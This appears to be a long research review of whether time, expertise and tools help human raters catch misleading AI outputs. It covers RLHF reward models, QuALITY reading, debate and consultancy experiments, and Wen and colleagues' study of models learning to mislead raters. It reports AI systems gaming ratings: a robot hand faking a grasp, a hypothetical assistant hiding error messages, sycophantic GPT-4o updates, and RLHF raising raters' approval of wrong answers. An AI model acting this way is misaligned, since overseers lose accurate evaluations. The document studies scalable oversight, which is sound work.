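# Do more time, expertise and tools keep human raters from being misled by AI outputs, and at what cost?

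## How raters judge AI outputs, and what it means to mislead them

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater might read two answers to a question and pick the better one, or read a program and decide whether it works. Developers use these judgments to measure how good a model is and to train it further. When a rater approves a wrong answer because it looks right, the measurement overstates the model's quality and the training rewards the mistake. Raters who have more time, know the subject, or can run code and search the web should catch more of these errors, but how many more, and at what cost, has to be measured.

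### From a rating to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn a higher numerical reward. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates it from people's judgments. OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this worked on simulated robots and Atari games. In the main example in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to a backflip. A simulated figure learned the move from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The figure went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than the person could watch. According to DeepMind (2017), a person had to review only about 0.1% of the behavior, and a learned predictor of the person's choices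 supplied the reward for the rest.

That predictor is called a reward model, and developers of language models adopted it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training procedure. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between the model's answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

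The fitting step usually relies on a simple formula. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and developers assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that best reproduce the raters' actual choices, and the formula does not include correctness. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the best-fitting model scores the wrong answer one point higher. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is only better than the others on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

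RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. By Lambert's account, developers also train models on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and AI systems supply much of the feedback that people used to give. People are still essential for establishing ground truth and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some developers now reward a model for meeting a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies, but *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to meet the rubric's literal criteria while overall quality falls.

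### Correctness, the rating and the stand-in

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often conflated as "human feedback". True correctness is what developers want. The human rating is one person's judgment of an output, typically made in limited time. The automatic stand-in is the score used in training, usually produced by a reward model, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

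In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem, 34 on average. Each unit test runs the program on one input and checks the result. The human rating was a student programmer's verdict after at most ten minutes. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in that imitated how raters worked. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the stand-in approved any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. Its correlation with a human verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two humans and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and a human verdict.

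Training favors anything that raises the score, whether or not correctness rises too, so the differences between these quantities don't average out over thousands of ratings as pure noise largely would. A program that handles only the two simplest inputs gets full marks from the stand-in. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), traces the problem to the data. A reward model may predict ratings well on the kinds of answers that raters saw, while optimization moves the language model toward answers that were rare or absent among them. Developers usually slow this process by adding a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, but Lambert considers some over-optimization unavoidable as long as the reward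 is a learned approximation.

Some ways of exploiting a reward model don't mislead people. A language model may learn to repeat rare word fragments that happen to raise its score, but any reader would reject the result. Exploits are more worrying when the reward model has inherited a weakness from the raters. Wen and colleagues point out that the language model is trained on the reward model's scores, not on the raters' verdicts, so it gets better at misleading people only if what works on the reward model also works on them. This happened in their experiments, where raters' approval of wrong outputs rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

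In the 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general theory of such cases. They assume a rater who judges sensibly but sees only part of what the AI did and fills in the rest from beliefs about what probably happened. Training then favors whatever looks best to the rater given those beliefs.

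Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that leaving the computer untouched is worth 1 point and a failed installation is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks it 80% likely that the assistant left the computer alone and 20% likely that it hid a failure, so the rater gives the run 0.8 points. A failed run that shows its error gets 0. Hiding the error therefore raises the score of a failed run by 0.8 points, which Lang and colleagues call the overestimation error. They prove that when the same events always look the same to the rater, a model that seems optimal to the rater but isn't must make its performance look better than it is, sacrifice some actual performance to make a good impression, or do both. The proof does not assume that the model intends to deceive.

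Ratings have also helped make a widely used product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI released the update because trials with a small number of users had gone well, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company blamed several changes in combination, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the harm came from the clicks alone.

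### Counting a rater's mistakes

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. The evaluation error rate is the share of judgments on all outputs, right or wrong, that disagree with the answer key. The two rates can change very differently. In the invented example below, a rater judges 100 outputs from a model before RLHF and 100 after it, and 50 outputs in each set are wrong.

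| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved (of 50) | 15 | 25 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 50) | 15 | 6 |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 50% |
| All outputs approved (of 100) | 50 | 69 |

Training has made all of the model's outputs more convincing, including the correct ones. The rater therefore wrongly rejects fewer good outputs, which almost offsets the increase in bad ones wrongly approved, so the rater's overall error rate barely changes. A developer who watched only approval would see it rise 19 points and conclude that the model had improved, even though its answers were still wrong half the time.

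The false positive rate is not enough by itself either, because a rater who rejected everything would score zero but have an evaluation error rate of 50% on these outputs. The rate also depends on the cutoff for approval. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence on a five-step scale and counted only answers above 50% as approval, so "unsure" answers never counted as false positives. Raters also approve wrong outputs for many reasons, including ignorance and haste. Persuadability measures only how often a rater approves a wrong output because of how it is presented. To isolate it, a researcher has to compare wrong outputs that differ in presentation but are otherwise equally hard to judge.

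### What time, expertise and tools each supply

A rater with enough time can read everything. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) deliberately gave people five minutes with stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. At a normal reading pace, even an able rater could not check an answer against the full story in that time.

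Raters can miss some errors no matter how long they spend reading, because they lack the expertise to recognize them. A layperson can read a wrong claim about a drug interaction ten times and find nothing odd, while a pharmacist might notice the error right away.

Tools give raters evidence that does not come from the model. A model's explanation may share the faults of its answer, because the model produced both. A rater who runs a program on a new input, or reads a passage in the source text, gets evidence that does not depend on how well the model explained its answer. OpenAI dealt with the deceptive robot hand in roughly this way. It added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth, without giving them more time or hiring better raters.

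In practice, time, expertise and tools depend on one another. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could write tests and run the code, but in the pilot they stuck to a few simple tests without large numbers or complicated text. Raters need expertise to choose a test that exposes a subtle bug, and time to write it. A study of "tool access" therefore measures its effect for raters with a particular level of skill and amount of time.

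### Where the answer key comes from

To count raters' mistakes, researchers need gold labels, the answers they treat as correct. Wen and colleagues note that experts working without a time limit typically provide these labels, often with several experts per item, and that this is too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Researchers can afford it for an experiment because they pay for the labels once, on a few hundred items, and can then score any number of cheaper raters against them.

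In both datasets in Wen and colleagues' study, people without a time limit determined what counted as correct. For QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, three to five people settled the right answer to each question. For APPS, a set of programming problems, people wrote the unit tests. Judging answers takes more steps where no test exists. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure for calibrating automatic judges in which specialists, such as tenured scholars or journalists with decades on one beat, apply written standards to a model's answers. A senior expert settles their disagreements, and if disagreement persists, the team revises the standard itself. The procedure thus allows that a flawed standard can make even an expert's label wrong.

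Following a 2021 proposal by Cotra, Bowman and colleagues built a research design around the gap between non-expert and expert judgment. They call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts score the result only at the end. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used existing gold labels instead of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who want software but lack the skill to check it.

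If an output misleads both the rater and the experts who set the gold labels, they agree on the wrong verdict and the mistake isn't counted. Testing the value of time against labels from untimed readers is also somewhat circular, because it measures how closely quick readers match slow ones on the assumption that the slow ones are right. Unit tests avoid part of this problem, although 34 tests can still miss a bug.

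### The ideal experiment

To measure how much each resource helps, researchers could have several groups of raters judge the same several hundred outputs, about half of them wrong. A baseline group would have little time, no special knowledge and no tools. Three other groups would each have one advantage over the baseline, either more time, subject knowledge or access to tools. Further groups would have combinations of these, since a tool may help little without enough time to use it. The researchers would report both error measures, the minutes spent and the pay for every group.

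Raters would not know which model produced an output or what result the researchers hoped for, and they would see the outputs in random order. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends similar precautions for people who label records of AI behavior. The gold labels would come from a method that none of the groups used. To measure persuadability, the set would include plain and polished versions of the same wrong answers.

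Researchers can randomly assign time and tools but not expertise. They have to recruit people who already have it, and those people may also be more careful or better paid, so comparisons of experts with novices will always be harder to interpret. Individual differences can be large even among people recruited in the same way, and in small groups they can matter more than how much time people get. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each of two tasks. On each task, one of the five, working without the model's help, far outscored the other four, by 84% to 57% on one and 89% to 49% on the other. Bowman and colleagues excluded both people from the results.

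The number of outputs also affects how reliably a study can detect whether a remedy works. If two conditions have false positive rates near 40%, each based on 100 independent judgments of wrong outputs, the standard error of the difference between them is about 7 percentage points. A remedy that cut the rate by 5 points could easily appear to have no effect or even raise the rate.

Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after training while keeping the raters' conditions constant. They used random assignment and did not tell raters which model produced which output. This is the right design for measuring how training affects raters, but it cannot show what an extra half hour or a better-qualified rater would have changed. They list the single skill level and the fixed time limits among their limitations.

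Even the ideal version of this test uses fixed outputs, whereas in real training the outputs change in response to the ratings. Training a model on careful experts' ratings can reward it for producing flaws that those experts miss. A fuller test would therefore train a separate copy of the model on each group's ratings, then have every group judge every copy's outputs.

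## Reading experiments that limit judges' time or access to the text

Long stories are useful for studying rating time because most adults could check an answer about one if they had time to read it. Most of this work uses QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues also used. Researchers have let people see its stories for 45 seconds, for a few minutes, for as long as they liked, or not at all. Participants mostly chose between possible answers instead of approving or rejecting a model's output, so the studies report accuracy and only rarely anything like a false positive rate. The results are still relevant to rating, because checking someone else's answer against the text also requires being able to find the answer there.

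### Timed and untimed readers

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions for *QuALITY* about 381 texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Hired writers, many of them with degrees or teaching experience in literature, read each text in full and wrote ten questions, each with four answer choices. For each question, five online workers read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three to five read the whole text with no time limit before answering.

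The timed workers got 48.2% of the questions right, where guessing would yield 25%. Individual untimed workers agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. The better-known figure for human accuracy, 93.5%, comes from a separate check in which three new readers voted on each of 367 questions. Their majority was right on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Voting cancels some individual errors, so 91.2% is the fairer figure to compare with the accuracy of a single timed worker.

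The gap is this wide partly by design. Pang and colleagues paid writers an extra $1.20 for each question that most timed workers got wrong and most untimed workers got right, and between rounds gave them feedback on how their questions had done. The untimed answers also helped set the gold labels, which probably widens the gap further.

A question belongs to the "hard" half of the dataset if most timed workers got it wrong, so low timed accuracy on hard questions follows from the definition and isn't evidence about the effect of time. Chance also affects which questions are labeled hard. If each of the five timed workers has an even chance of getting a question right, at least three will miss it half the time. A fresh group of five timed workers would therefore probably do better on the hard questions than the original five did. Later studies drew their questions from this half, or picked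 wrong answers that had tempted the timed workers, so they tested hurried judges on material chosen for being difficult under time pressure.

Timed accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the limit stayed at 45 seconds and the writers had a strong incentive to set harder questions. This 19-point gain is larger than most of the effects in the rest of this literature. Pang and colleagues think the workers had found better ways to search.

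QuALITY is obsolete as a test of language models. The best model that Pang and colleagues tried in 2021 scored 55.4%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a language model with the full text scored 92.5% on hard questions, although the study used two answer options instead of four and kept only questions on which all the untimed readers agreed. The dataset is still useful for studying people, because their reading speed has not changed.

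### What each judgment cost

Based on the reported pay, a judgment cost about $0.33 in a timed task and $0.73 in an untimed one. A timed task paid $2.25 plus an average bonus of $1.03 for ten questions, a total of $3.28. An untimed task paid $6.50 plus an average bonus of $8.13 for 20 questions about one text, a total of $14.63.

On these figures, raising accuracy from 48% to 91% only slightly more than doubles the price per judgment. But the untimed workers read each text once and then answered 20 questions about it, taking 50 to 60 minutes in all. Someone rating one answer about one document would have to do all the reading for a single judgment. Such a story ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so at the untimed workers' rate of about $16 an hour, the reading alone would cost $4 to $8. That is 12 to 24 times the price of a timed judgment. The $0.73 figure applies only where a developer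 can have one person judge many outputs about the same source.

### Ninety seconds with the story

Most rating jobs would pay for between 45 seconds and an hour of a rater's time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) worked at the lower end of that range in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They tested whether seeing a case for each of two answers helps people who can't read the whole source. They reduced each question to the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and hired writers to argue for each in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts from the story.

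The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the story and then 30 seconds to choose an answer. They were given the story alone, the story and the extracts, or the story, the extracts and the arguments. Each judge could take part in all three conditions but never saw the same question twice, and three judges answered each question.

In a breakdown that covers about half of the questions, judges' accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments, compared with 50% for guessing. Pointing people to relevant sentences therefore raised accuracy by about five points without giving them more time, and adding a written argument for each side didn't raise it further.

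A pilot with fewer judges tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the paper gives two somewhat different accounts of the results. The main text says the limit made virtually no difference, and that judges were if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. Appendix F says that accuracy rose very slightly from 60 to 90 seconds, and that the increase with longer limits was largest for judges who had only the story. Both accounts could be true, since they concern partly different comparisons, but they leave it unclear whether the last 30 seconds helped anyone. The 120-second limit was also used only in the final round, when the judges had had the most practice. Practice should have raised their accuracy in that round, so the lack of a clear gain is slight evidence against a real benefit from the extra time.

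One reason for the flat result may be that judges didn't use the time they had. In the main experiment, median times were 69 seconds with the story alone and 54 to 57 seconds in the other conditions. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. Parrish and colleagues also gave judges a good reason to hurry by paying $0.15 per judgment, plus $0.40 for a right answer. A judge who spent 60 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time would earn $24.60 an hour. The same judge spending 90 seconds could earn at most $22, even with a perfect score. Raters who are given more time but still paid per judgment may keep working quickly to earn more.

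### Five minutes and a reward for abstaining

The follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges more time, up to five minutes per judgment. The researchers also chose the judges more carefully, keeping the better-performing half of 32 freelancers after a pilot. All judges could see the story and the extracts, and in one condition they also saw the arguments. After a first judgment, they received further extracts or counter-arguments and had another five minutes to judge again.

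Judges could also abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. But judges were overconfident, and some said they disliked looking indecisive, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75% and told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly. The first judgments were as follows.

| What judges saw besides the story | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
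|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | Weak | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Extracts and arguments | Weak | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Extracts | Strong | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Extracts and arguments | Strong | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

The stronger reward cut the share of wrong answers by 3 to 7 points, but it cut the share of right answers by more. For judges without arguments, the ratio of right to wrong answers barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.6. They answered less often but didn't get much better at telling which of their answers were shaky. For judges with arguments, the ratio rose from 3.6 to 4.5, which might mean that caution protects people from persuasive text in particular, and that raters allowed to say "I don't know" are harder to mislead. But when the researchers excluded abstentions, neither the arguments nor the incentives had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, so this is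 a hint at most.

If the judges who had five minutes and abstained under the weak reward had guessed instead, about 79% of the answers given without arguments would have been right, compared with roughly 73% in the 90-second study. The five-minute judges had passed a stricter selection, though, which could easily explain the six-point difference. A comparison within the five-minute study is cleaner. Between the first and second judgments, people without arguments got up to five more minutes and some extra extracts. Under the weak reward, their share of right answers stayed at 74.8%. Under the strong reward, it rose from 63.3% to 66.7% as some abstentions turned into right answers, while the share of wrong answers did not change.

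As in the 90-second study, people spent less time than the limit allowed. In the pilot, when the judges who went on to the main experiment first had access to the story, half finished within 117 seconds and three quarters within 195. The story takes 15 minutes to read, so they were searching it, probably with the extracts as a guide.

### Judges who never see the story

Other experiments set no time limit but withheld the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges a hard QuALITY question, two possible answers and someone to talk to who had read the story. In the version they call consultancy, that person argues for one of the answers, and a coin toss decides whether it is the right one. Judges can ask questions for as many rounds as they like, but they see only the parts of the story that the consultant quotes. Michael and colleagues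 intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater depends on a model that knows more and may not be honest.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. This is close to a false positive rate, although each wrong answer came with someone trying to sell it. Overall accuracy in human consultancy was 74%. When two people argued for opposite answers, it rose to 84%. (The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, with a somewhat different mix of participants, so this comparison is not perfectly controlled.)

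Judges had no deadline, but each extra round cost them a little. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A further round pays for itself if it raises that probability by about 3.5% of its value, for example from 80% to 83%. That is a low bar, and consultancies still failed to clear it. They ran for four rounds on average and yielded about 0.01 points of information per round, a fifth of what a round cost. The average judge would have scored better by declaring the odds even at the start and leaving. Debates took 2.7 rounds and yielded nine times as much per round.

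In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When a consultant is hiding the decisive passage, extra rounds mostly add more talk without revealing it. Debate judges saw even less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancy, but an opponent had every reason to quote what the other side left out. Still, in 38% of the mistakes in debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater.

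Khan and colleagues found the same ordering with language models as the advisers. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% when a single model argued for one answer, and 88% when two models debated. Transcripts were at most 900 words long. Letting judges interrupt a debate with questions made no difference to accuracy. With a single adviser, the most common mistake was again failing to get the key quotations from a model arguing for the wrong answer.

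How well these results apply to real models depends on how well the models argue for falsehoods. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues then selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, with language models as judges, and accuracy fell as the consultants improved. I expect the 40% figure for skilled humans to be the better guide to future models, but neither study measured this directly.

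### Specialists against a countdown

A pathology experiment used experts and showed wrong AI answers to people who had already got the question right. None of the reading studies did either. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained specialists to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Each specialist judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each session.

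The researchers counted a case of automation bias, a form of over-reliance, when a specialist's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cutoff used for a genetic test, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the specialist's second estimate followed the AI's. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change the rate, although an experiment of this size could have missed a change of three or four percentage points. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is much lower than a false positive rate would be.

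When specialists did follow bad advice, they seemed to make larger errors under time pressure. Their estimates were off from the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 points, reflecting wide variation among only 19 cases in each condition. Across all the images, specialists moved about 49% of the way from their own estimate toward the AI's without the countdown and 55% with it, a statistically significant increase. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same experiment and also found that the AI's estimate had more influence under time pressure.

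Other studies of time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which tight time limits made it harder for people to depart from an AI's predictions of student performance, and a study of consumer prices in which time pressure had no such effect. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports only a marginal increase in over-reliance, in a condition where people received the AI's advice after making their own decision.

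### Newer experiments on time

Many recent studies record how long people take without controlling it, which makes the times hard to interpret. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer decision times were associated with more resistance to wrong AI advice, but also with more rejection of right advice. Slow judges may have been more skeptical of everything. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took longest over the most persuasive explanations, while explanations in general increased reliance mainly on wrong predictions. Evidently, people who spend longer reading an explanation are not necessarily checking it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which varied the length of AI answers, could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time and recommends time limits for future work.

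Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, randomly assigned time limits. Their 393 participants read seven documents about a polluted water supply and wrote an essay on whether a town should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the session, and some not at all. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy.

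| Access to the chatbot | Score, 10 minutes | Score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who began with the documents gained three to four points from the extra 20 minutes, while people who began with the chatbot gained about one. Those who had the chatbot only at the beginning gained almost nothing, even though the long session gave them 20 minutes to work without it. People who began with the chatbot also consulted few additional documents while writing when they had more time. The experiment does not show whether time protects anyone from a wrong answer, because the task was to write an essay and Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misreported a document. It does suggest that a rater who reads the model's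 answer before the source may waste much of any extra time.

### Does time help only once it reaches the evidence?

One hypothesis would explain why two minutes looked no better than one while an unhurried reading looked so much better than 45 seconds. Extra time may do little until it is long enough for a judge to reach the evidence that decides the question. A simple model shows when to expect this. Suppose a judge reads from the beginning at a steady pace, needs T minutes for the whole text, and stops after t minutes. The answer depends on k separate passages at random places, and a judge who has not reached all of them guesses between two options. The chance of a right answer is then

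½ + ½ (t/T)^k.

For a story that takes 20 minutes to read, this gives:

| Reading time | One decisive passage | Three decisive passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 2 minutes | 55.0% | 50.1% |
| 5 minutes | 62.5% | 50.8% |
| 10 minutes | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |

If the answer to a question depends on one passage, every minute of reading helps equally, but if it depends on three, almost all of the benefit comes near the end. QuALITY contains both kinds of question. Untimed readers said that 26% of the hard questions required at least a third of the text, while about 19% required only a sentence or two.

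The model fits the pilots at 60, 90 and 120 seconds, but this doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Even when a single passage decides the answer, the model predicts that doubling the time from one minute to two adds only 2.5 points, which a small pilot could easily miss. The three minutes per question that Wen and colleagues allowed fall in the same flat part of the model's curve. Real judges also do much better at short limits than the model predicts, because they search for keywords and pick up hints from the wording of the options. In 2021 a language model trained on QuALITY scored 43.3% without seeing the stories, not far below the 48.2% that people scored in 45 seconds.

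Other results fit better with a version of the hypothesis in which judges need the right evidence rather than more minutes. Extracts raised accuracy when judges had a fixed 90 seconds, and practice at searching raised it when they had a fixed 45 seconds. Debate judges did well after seeing a few percent of a story, whereas consultancy judges could keep asking questions and still miss the passage that mattered. Time seems to help to the extent that it lets judges find the decisive evidence, and other kinds of help can get them to it faster.

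The experiments so far compare different judges on different questions, under pay schemes that often rewarded haste. A gradual rise in accuracy between five minutes and a full reading therefore remains as plausible as a sudden one. A direct test would randomly assign judges to spend perhaps 1, 5, 15 or 30 minutes with the same stories, pay them by the hour and record which passages they opened.

Under either pattern, going from one minute to two helps judges little on a text of this length, and a full reading costs several dollars, so the difference between the patterns matters less for setting a time budget. Extracts cost much less. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checked AI answers faster with automatically selected extracts than with the full document. But a person or a program has to choose the extracts. In the 90-second study, a writer for each side chose them.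 A dishonest consultant choosing alone can omit the passage that would settle the question.

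## Raters facing a model trained to win approval

Unlike the consultants and debaters in the reading experiments, a model in RLHF is not instructed to persuade. The before-and-after comparison by Wen and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the most direct measurement of what RLHF does to raters. The comparison is disputed because three other researchers examined the code and found serious faults in the training.

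### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, the model received a QuALITY question with two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. It had to pick one and write an argument for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program to solve a problem from APPS.

Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both in versions with about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. They first trained the reading model to imitate 531 answers with arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate experiments, and the programming model to imitate 2,148 correct programs. This produced the "before" models. Further training with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced the "after" models.

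Wen and colleagues did three training runs, each with its own reward. For one reading run, they trained a reward model on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' judges, who had assessed answers and arguments with no time limit. This is the task-specific reward. For the other reading run, they used 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers. This general reward is closer to what a chatbot developer might use. The programming run used the stand-in that approved any program passing the two simplest tests.

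### Screening and pay

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelancing site Upwork. After each person had judged ten practice arguments, the researchers dropped ten people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining 35 had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen beside the model's argument.

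For the programming task, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept ten. Some of those dropped had submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's work, and others had written tests in the wrong format and then blamed the program. The remaining ten had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying, so they could not easily paste the code into a chatbot.

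This screening probably makes the results conservative, since a rating operation that kept raters who habitually agree would presumably approve more wrong answers.

A correct verdict on a reading answer paid $3 and any other verdict $1.50. For three minutes' work that comes to between $30 and $60 an hour, so low pay is not an obvious explanation for the mistakes. Programming pay depended on confidence as well:

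| Programming verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues deliberately made "unsure" unattractive, and they warn against reading the confidence labels as true probabilities. Their payment scheme rewards bluffing. A programmer with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting doubt. Some of the approvals they recorded may therefore be guesses that would have become "unsure" under a more cautious scheme, such as that of Parrish and colleagues, who paid their judges to abstain when in doubt. The same incentive applied before and after training, so it affects the level of the false positive rate more than the change in it.

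### How often wrong outputs got through

The human study took 150 hours. In each of the three comparisons, raters judged both models' outputs on 250 questions, and no rater saw the same question twice.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
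| Evaluation error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluation error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Approval rose in all three runs, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses this result as its example of training gone wrong, reports a 1.8-point drop in correctness under the general reward.

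These figures also reveal where the extra approval came from. Raters' approvals are either of right outputs or of wrong ones, and their errors are either wrong outputs approved or right outputs rejected. Adding the approval rate to the error rate therefore gives

approval + error = correctness + 2 × (share of all outputs that are wrong and approved).

Under the general reward, the changes on the left add up to 16.8 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so the share of outputs that were wrong and approved rose by 9.3 points, nearly all of the 9.4-point gain in approval. If correctness stayed flat in programming, wrong outputs account for nearly all of the gain there too. Under the task-specific reward, again assuming flat correctness, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points while approved right answers fell by about 5, so in each run the gain in approval came mainly from wrong outputs.

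An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two answers looks worse than chance, partly because "unsure" counted as disagreement, so a rater who was unsure about a right answer was marked wrong. On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues, the critics, measured the starting model's accuracy at about 35%, similar to the original result. Someone who rejected every program unread would then have been wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the programmers who spent nine minutes on each one after the model was trained.

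Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both models got wrong. Each reading question had two options, so the two models had picked the same wrong answer and raters were comparing two arguments for it. The 24-point rise must therefore come from the arguments, which makes the reading result a good test of persuadability. In programming, two wrong programs can contain different bugs, so some of the 18-point rise may come from bugs that are harder to find however the code is laid out.

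Sampling error is unlikely to explain either rise. About 100 questions in each comparison had two wrong outputs, so the standard error is again roughly 7 points. A test on each rater's change in error rate gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading runs and 0.049 for programming. The programming result is fragile because it comes from only ten raters.

### Did the raters try less hard?

The time records are evidence against the idea that boredom or fatigue led raters to approve more of everything. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes for both models. The programmers spent an average of 540 seconds on a program from the starting model and 558 seconds on one from the trained model, and they wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests for the trained model's programs.

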